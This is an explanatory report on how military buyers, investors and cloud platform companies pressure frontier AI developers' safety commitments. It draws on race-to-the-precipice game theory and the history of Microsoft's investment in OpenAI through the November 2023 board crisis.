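# National security demand, capital markets and platform competition as pressures on frontier AI developers

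## Frontier developers, their safety commitments and three sources of pressure

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of the day. At the end of 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each has published promises to keep dangerous models under control. Each also needs enormous sums of money, scarce chips and at least the tolerance of governments, and since 2018 the providers of these things have gained influence over the developers. Armed forces buy the models. Investors and lenders have put in hundreds of billions of dollars. The technology companies that rent them computers often sell competing models. It is hard to establish whether any of this changed what the developers did about safety, because companies also change their safety practices for reasons of their own.

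### Who owns the companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 that subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, though it held 26% of the shares when the reorganisation closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. By September 2026 Microsoft's stake had fallen to 24%, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

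OpenAI still raises its money privately. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, along with agreements to work with Amazon and Nvidia on computing. OpenAI went back to investors in the autumn. It first sought $30 billion or more, then settled for less as AI shares fell, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which relies on people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

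Researchers who doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely left it and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, makes the Claude models. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion in total and was valued at around $1.5 trillion. Of that money, $81.3 billion came from the public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the rest came from a private sale to seven technology companies. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

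Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, has merged with SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. Google and Meta had large, profitable advertising businesses long before they trained frontier models, so they can pay for much of their AI development out of income.

| Company | Ownership and control in late 2026 | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors; Microsoft holds about 24% | $122 billion round in March 2026; about $11 billion more in November; sales of ChatGPT and other products |
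| Anthropic | Listed; founders hold just over half of the ordinary votes, and a trust elects most directors; Amazon has 14.7% and Google 13.7%, without votes | $107 billion from the listing and private sale; sales of Claude |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, a listed company; its two founders hold most of the votes | Advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Advertising |
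| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | $75 billion from SpaceX's listing; SpaceX's other businesses |

Developers elsewhere have much less funding. DeepSeek, in China, was close to a $12 billion funding round in October 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

### What a safety commitment is, and who can enforce it

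The commitment most specific to this industry is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, tests or halts. Under a typical provision, if tests show that a model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until certain protections are in place. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, when the company was, according to the essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, worth about $4 billion.

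Each developer writes the thresholds in its safety framework, runs many of the tests and judges the results. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, and have done so. Enforcement therefore falls mostly to the bodies that oversee management. At OpenAI these include the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, whose chair, Zico Kolter, attends meetings of the company's own board only as a non-voting observer. At Anthropic the board has this role. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 adds outside enforcement by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that do not.

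Some frameworks provide for a pause, which can mean that a developer stops training a model, stops its own staff from using it, or delays its release. Stopping training can leave rented computers idle, stopping internal use slows the company's engineers, and delaying release postpones income.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. The developer enforces it by watching for misuse and closing accounts, which works less well when customers reach the model indirectly. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic concedes in its stock market filing that its customer identity checks vary with how customers access the model.

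Large customers, especially governments, negotiate their own contracts, which can include limits on use. Either party can then sue over a breach, but outsiders usually cannot, even when the limit is meant to protect them. The two parties can also agree to remove the limit at any time.

Public pledges in speeches, open letters or blog posts are the least binding commitments. A consumer protection agency might act if a pledge misled buyers, but in practice enforcement comes from customers, the press and employees who threaten to leave. Pledges are also often conditional, which makes a breach hard to identify. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

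A legal duty is the one kind of commitment that a developer cannot withdraw by itself. Regulators and courts enforce most such duties, but the duty of a public benefit corporation is hard to enforce. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* fairly describes the result as "legal latitude" for the board, since directors may put safety ahead of profit but nobody can easily force them to do so.

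Only shareholders, not the people the stated purpose is meant to benefit, can sue over that balance. In a listed Delaware company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts defer to directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the Trust as Anthropic's main addition to this basic form. The Trust changes who picks the directors who interpret the duty but leaves the duty as loose as before.

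*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers the hardest case, a decision not to start the next training run, and concludes that almost nobody could impose it. A board can dismiss a chief executive, a regulator can withdraw a licence and a researcher can resign in public, but the essay argues that none of these affects that decision unless the board is accountable for something other than the share price. This seems about right for training, which happens out of sight, but it is too pessimistic about release, where a customer can refuse a contract and a government can withhold a licence.

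### How states, investors and platform companies apply pressure

A state can buy from a developer, exclude it, license it or compel it. The Pentagon (the US defence department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) can offer a contract on its own terms, and a developer that refuses them gives up the income. Exclusion can also affect a developer's private business. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets the US government exclude a supplier's products from government systems and from contractors' work for the government, so the supplier may lose private customers who have no complaint against it.

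Licensing works through export controls, which require a company to get a licence before goods, software or access reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. For a model that people use over the internet, this requirement can apply to a large share of customers and some of the company's own staff. Compulsion requires a statute, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the US president order companies to put government contracts ahead of other work.

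Governments can also apply pressure less formally. Anthropic told prospective investors that its public positions on AI could lead to investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in public purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. A government can use any of these powers to demand stricter safeguards as easily as looser ones, and officials may have good grounds for either. An army that depends on a supplier, for example, has reason to worry about limits that the supplier can reinterpret during an operation.

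Investors can fund a company, sell its shares, sue it or vote. Voting is the weakest of these for the developers in the table, since founders or a foundation can outvote ordinary shareholders in at least four of the five. Selling matters because a company whose shares fall gets less for the next ones it issues, and the shares it gives its employees are worth less, so they have more reason to leave. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value Anthropic at a discount because its directors must weigh more than profit. If they did, caution would lower the company's valuation even if no shareholder asked it to be less careful.

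Buyers of newly listed shares can sue if the company's S-1, the registration document it files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, misstates something important. This gives safety promises in the S-1 some legal force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to word them cautiously. Investors don't always want speed, either. Anthropic warns them that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, and a shareholder who believes this should want more testing. But David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race while it admitted that safety might fall behind.

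A platform company is a large technology company that controls cloud computing, devices, software distribution or chips that AI developers depend on. It can supply a developer, distribute the developer's models, copy its products or cut it off. Anthropic warns in its filing that the big cloud providers have their own models and could favour them in price, placement, integration with other software or access to computing capacity. Such a threat can influence a developer with few other suppliers even if the provider never carries it out.

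Developers also take on debts through compute commitments, which are long-term contracts to buy or lease computing capacity, often payable whether or not the developer uses it. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business, which is also a competitor, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the monthly bill at about $3.1 billion once all the capacity is running. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. This comparison exaggerates the strain, because revenue was growing very fast and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of cash on hand even before the listing. He also puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Because Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models while much of its cost is fixed, a long pause in releases would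 hurt it far more than it would hurt a company that could stop paying for computing capacity.

Microsoft, in turn, depends on OpenAI for revenue. Its agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales, Infobae reported. As a supplier, Microsoft therefore has a lot to lose from a dispute with OpenAI.

One company may exert several of these pressures at once. Google trains frontier models, owns part of Anthropic and rents it computers. Backers from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's autumn funding round, and a foreign investor close to its government could use a shareholding to advance that state's interests. It is therefore safer to analyse each case by the mechanism that operated than by the company involved.

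### What it takes to show that pressure changed a decision

To claim that pressure changed a safety decision, one needs an earlier commitment, a pressure that reached the people in charge, a later decision that departs from the commitment, and a reason to reject other explanations. That reason is usually the hardest to find. Dates can establish the order of events but not which one caused the decision, because many things happened to these companies in the same few months.

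Suppose a developer has promised eight weeks of testing before each release, but signs a large compute commitment and then releases its next model after three weeks. Financial pressure may be the cause, but there are other possible explanations. Perhaps the developer had new evidence about the risk, because models of similar ability had been in public use for a year without the feared harm. Perhaps the new model passed every test so easily that five more weeks of the same tests would have revealed nothing. Or the managers may never have believed in the eight-week period and were waiting for an opportunity to drop it.

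Some kinds of evidence can separate these possibilities. An internal message in which the finance department asks for an earlier date would be strong evidence, as would sworn testimony. So would a comparison with a rival that saw the same evidence about risk, had no such bills to pay and kept to its schedule. A return to eight weeks once the bills were covered would also suggest a financial motive. A public explanation from the company is some evidence, but managers have an obvious interest in citing science when they gave in to a customer, and sometimes in blaming a competitor for what they wanted to do anyway.

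Managers' own beliefs are the hardest explanation to rule out, because belief and commercial interest often lead to the same decisions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic describes using AI to build better AI as central to its business and expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. A founder who thinks a careful company must stay at the frontier to do any good could choose the same plan without encouragement from investors.

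Stock market filings need particular caution as evidence. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks before going public. Including a pressure in such a list shows that a company's lawyers could imagine it and wanted protection from lawsuits about it, but not that it ever altered a decision.

The test will also miss some real cases. A developer that expects trouble from a customer or a lender may never make the commitment, so there is nothing to compare with what it later did.

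## What models of a race predict about safety

Because evidence about motives is scarce, some researchers instead model a simple race between developers. They work out what a self-interested developer would do and which conditions would make it less careful. The resulting numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. The models are useful mainly for showing whether a pressure should make developers more or less careful, and why.

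### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Much later work extends or criticizes this model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

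A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. A company can have a high e without hating its rivals, for example if coming second would bankrupt it.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only with safety below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If the rival holds back, the leader wins and the rival gets 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. The rival therefore holds back as long as

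s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can get without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it races or waits. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the rival could win with safety of almost 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from waiting. Raising enmity to 1 lowers the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Doubling the lead to 0.4, with enmity still at 0.5, raises safety to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

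The leader in this model would choose complete safety if it had no rivals, and it takes risks only because a rival would otherwise overtake it. The further ahead it is, the more careful it can be. Anthropic's later clause about holding a significant lead is based on the same reasoning.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill and resources matter much more than cutting corners, and the risk is lower. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

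| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, the danger rises because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. More teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

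More surprisingly, information about capabilities never makes the race safer than it would be if no team knew any capabilities, even its own. A team that knows nothing about the gap between it and its rivals has little reason to cut safety, since a small cut would change the result only if the gap happened to be tiny. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows that it must cut safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and capability matters little, though, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups merge, share discoveries and build trust, but note that secrecy about capabilities can hinder trust.

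### When developers can watch each other

The result about information depends heavily on each team choosing its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that teams in such a game cannot watch a rival and respond. In their model, two firms advance until they decide to stop permanently, and a disaster can happen only while at least one is still advancing. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen, because it knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

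If a firm would be slow to learn that its rival had stopped, both may race until disaster occurs. If the firms doubt each other's rationality enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. What the firms do depends on the hazard, a measure of how quickly disaster tends to strike if they race:

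- below (1 − g)(α − β), they can't sustain a joint slowdown to the pace of safety research;
- between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a joint slowdown are equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, the slowdown is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms could both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects of the other, although both would be better off slowing down. If the hazard is constant, a higher β lowers the first threshold. Oddly, this means that firms that hurt each other more find it easier to keep to a joint slowdown, because racing together leaves them worse off. In the 2013 model, by contrast, more enmity always makes things worse.

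Secrecy makes the slowdown harder to sustain. If a firm can develop a model privately for a time L before its rival finds out, it can build a lead of L(1 − g), and in the middle range of hazard the slowdown survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. Developers release models often and can revise their plans, so this setup seems closer to the present industry than a single choice of s does. The older result would apply if one training run could settle the race before anyone had time to respond.

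Other models divide the race into many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that follow safety procedures pay a cost and advance more slowly in every round. Developers also share the income from the AI market in proportion to their speed, so careless ones earn more even before anyone has won. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game to examine how the outcome depends on which developers compete with which. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Each unsafe choice a company makes raises its chance of losing all its earnings, but its rivals keep theirs, so the model is a poor description of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone.

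Participants in a laboratory experiment behaved roughly as the theory suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they responded to their opponent's last move and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. But they were playing a simplified game and did not have a company's lawyers, customers or reputation to consider.

### The conditions for cooperation

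Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) when competing companies would invest in safety on the understanding that others would too. They identified five factors that make this more likely: confidence that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone is careful, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from being careless alone, and a large loss if everyone is careless.

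Suppose a developer values the outcome at 3 if both it and its rival are careful, 1 if neither is, 2 if it alone is careless and 0 if it alone is careful. If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, the developer does better on average by being careful when 3p > 2p + (1 − p), or when p is above one half. If being careful alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, p would only need to be above one third. But if being careless alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the developer would do better by being careless however much it trusted its rival. This last case is a prisoner's dilemma, and only a change in the payoffs can solve it. In the other two cases, better information about what the rival intends may be enough.

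Askell and colleagues are more hopeful than a single-round game would suggest, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward care and punish carelessness. They argue that drug companies, which have good reason to hurry, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the seller. AI developers face weaker versions of all three. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and no company could pay for the damage from a very large accident.

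An industry can also regulate itself, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties. Close competition makes cooperation harder, which is consistent with the role of Δ in the 2013 model. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Such a promise would lower a developer's enmity towards one kind of rival.

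The whole analysis rests on an acknowledged assumption that being first brings some advantage. In many markets, later entrants do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. The race may also have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and existential risk rises. If the market is large enough, firms keep racing even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

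Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts to put numbers on the effect of rivalry. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Delay during this period gives safety research more time. A rule binding all developers would accept another month of delay if it reduced the accumulated hazard by more than r, the monthly discount rate on future profits. A racing developer demands a larger reduction:

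Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning that prize. The first term is Nr because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the developer demands a reduction of 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

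In this scenario, the racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If only one developer slows down that much, its rivals slow a little too, and the risk falls to 57%. Making every developer spend 25% of its computing on safety research, up from 5%, reduces the risk only to about 54%, because developers then race faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

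These figures illustrate the mechanism but can't establish that rivalry sets the industry's pace. Gan took the 75% from a published scenario, assumed that racing developers put half their computing into capability research, and then chose κ to produce that behaviour. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the contest for the prize accounts for an average of 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers that he cites have medians of 5 to 10%, though an estimate that assumes a full-speed race should be higher than a general one.

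### Where the three pressures enter

National security demand most clearly affects enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival state seemed unacceptable, which is what a value of e near 1 means. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Because a catastrophe hits every player, it cancels out when a player compares moving first with waiting, and only the fear of coming second affects the choice.

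*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is small, racing adds danger for little gain. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad it would be to come second. Governments can influence developers' beliefs about that, as well as their contracts.

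Capital increases a developer's capability, so funding one company heavily can widen its lead and leave it more room for safety, while funding several close rivals narrows the gap. Investors raise e if they pay much more for the company in first place. Compute commitments act like a higher r in Gan's formula, because the bills continue during a delay. With three developers, each additional 1% a month in r raises by 3 points the reduction in hazard that a racing developer demands. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that larger resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the market is above or below a certain size.

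Platform companies mostly affect the number of teams and the distance between them. A cloud provider keeps more developers in the race by renting computers to several of them, and fewer by cutting one off. Google's shares in Anthropic should reduce its enmity towards that rival, because Google gains something if Anthropic succeeds, even while the two compete for customers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the 2013 model to study a related idea, a promise to give away part of any extreme profits, which makes winning less valuable.

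The 2013 model has one winner, but several developers can sell frontier models at the same time. This lowers e, because a developer in second place still earns revenue. It also means a careful leader can't protect anyone from a careless company behind it, since each developer's models pose their own risk.

The model also leaves out customers who pay for safety. If their business restores a fraction m of the ground a team loses in the race by adding safety, the team's score becomes c − (1 − m)s, and the leader can maintain safety of Δ/(e(1 − m)) and still win. With a lead Δ of 0.2 and enmity e of 0.5, raising m from 0 to 0.5 increases safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

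A government buyer that penalises restrictions makes m negative, at least where the restriction helps keep the model safe. At m = −0.5, safety falls to about 0.27 and the chance of disaster rises to 73%. These figures understate the buyer's influence. In the race model, a team with a large enough lead always chooses full safety, but a government that withdraws contracts over a restriction makes caution expensive even for a developer with no close rival.

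## Platform money and the crisis at OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI's founders expected safe AGI to cost a great deal but thought donors, rather than investors, would pay for it, as OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter about its structure. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave roughly $40 million. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips for a single project, a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought they would lose too much money on the deal, and Google took it instead.

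Many of these details come from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. The suit made years of internal messages public. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. The documents are a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support his claims.

By March 2019 OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. A cloud company could provide the money on better terms than most investors because it already owned data centres, would get much of its investment back as fees for using them, and could use a famous customer to attract others. Amazon had supplied OpenAI with $50 million of computing for $10 million, and in 2016 Microsoft won OpenAI's business by offering to donate $50 million of computing over three years. By 2019 Microsoft had another motive, because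 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had become "very, very worried" after comparing the company's ability to train models with Google's.

### What Microsoft got for its money

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company to take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told colleagues that the cap wasn't much of a constraint because it was larger than 90% of public companies. She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling computing to OpenAI, which the cap didn't cover.

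In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another billion. It received exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to sell OpenAI's technology. It also gained an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including changes of structure, payments to investors, mergers and dissolution, because these needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

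Some of Microsoft's support came as computing rather than cash. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* links the first $1 billion to services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft also gave OpenAI a discount, according to Quartz (2026). It added up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Press reports later that year said much of the $10 billion would also come as computing, delivered in instalments, and that OpenAI had received only a fraction of it.

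Microsoft's total investment of about $13 billion entitled it to a return of up to $92 billion, or about seven times its money. According to California Insider, this cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, plus an adjustment for inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. At 20% a year it would double in less than four years, and the longer OpenAI took to pay, the less would be left for the nonprofit.

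Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. These terms were meant to keep the most powerful systems out of a commercial partner's hands, but they also gave Microsoft a reason to care who sat on the board.

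*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites reports that a 2023 agreement made the test for AGI financial, defining AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, Microsoft would keep its licence until OpenAI had technology that could repay it. The clause appears to have ended in April 2026.

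Microsoft's money also affected what OpenAI worked on. In March 2019 OpenAI said it would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. By 2022 the goal that people inside the company cited most often was $100 million of revenue, according to notes Mira Murati, then a vice president, made at the time. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI had to reach this target to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response.

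This is strong evidence of pressure. But OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to license some of its technology through Microsoft, so its turn towards business began well before the revenue target. The evidence is also about sales and doesn't show that OpenAI skipped a safety test to make them.

### Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic

Anthropic made similar deals in 2023, but with two suppliers, Google and Amazon. Google reportedly invested about $300 million early in the year and in October agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, $500 million of it immediately. Amazon announced in September that it would invest up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion, for a minority stake. Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider, agreed to train models on Amazon's own chips and promised Amazon's cloud customers access to future models.

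The US competition regulator, the FTC, later studied these two partnerships and Microsoft's, and counted more than $20 billion of investment across the three. FTC staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. With two rival suppliers, Anthropic had an alternative if one became difficult. OpenAI had no such alternative while its cloud contract was exclusive.

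### A board with no duty to investors

The nonprofit's board controlled the company and was OpenAI's main protection against its investors. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

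The board could dismiss the chief executive by itself, but under the 2019 terms it needed Microsoft's consent to close the company or merge it with another. OpenAI had said that its promise to help a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it could mean a merger, even one that left investors with nothing, but Microsoft, its largest investor, could block such a merger.

The board also depended on management for information. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from social media that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman said that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

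By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. Toner, McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo were outside directors. For about a year, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman. He wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He testified that he didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

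### Five days in November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the board told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that it would dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. It dismissed him at noon the next day, California time, and said in a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he and the head of research left the company within hours.

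On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, including compensation for the shares they would give up.

Around this time the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. The talks soon collapsed over what he called practical obstacles. The Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner denying that she arranged the call or that directors other than Sutskever supported a merger.

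On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues. He later testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor.

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the evening. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the count at more than 750. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that Nadella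 called for changes in OpenAI's governance and said that "surprises are bad".

The people who signed had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible new directors by text. GeekWire obtained the names when the exchange became evidence. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected because of their ties to competitors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too unpredictable. Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

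OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. The new board consisted of Summers, D'Angelo and the technology executive Bret Taylor. Altman came back as chief executive without a board seat, which he regained in 2024. Meyer (2023) noted in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Altman also faced an internal investigation.

### Was it a dispute about safety?

Fortune (2023) reported that Shear denied the board had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, the law firm that carried out the internal investigation similarly concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, the new board had hired the firm, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings.

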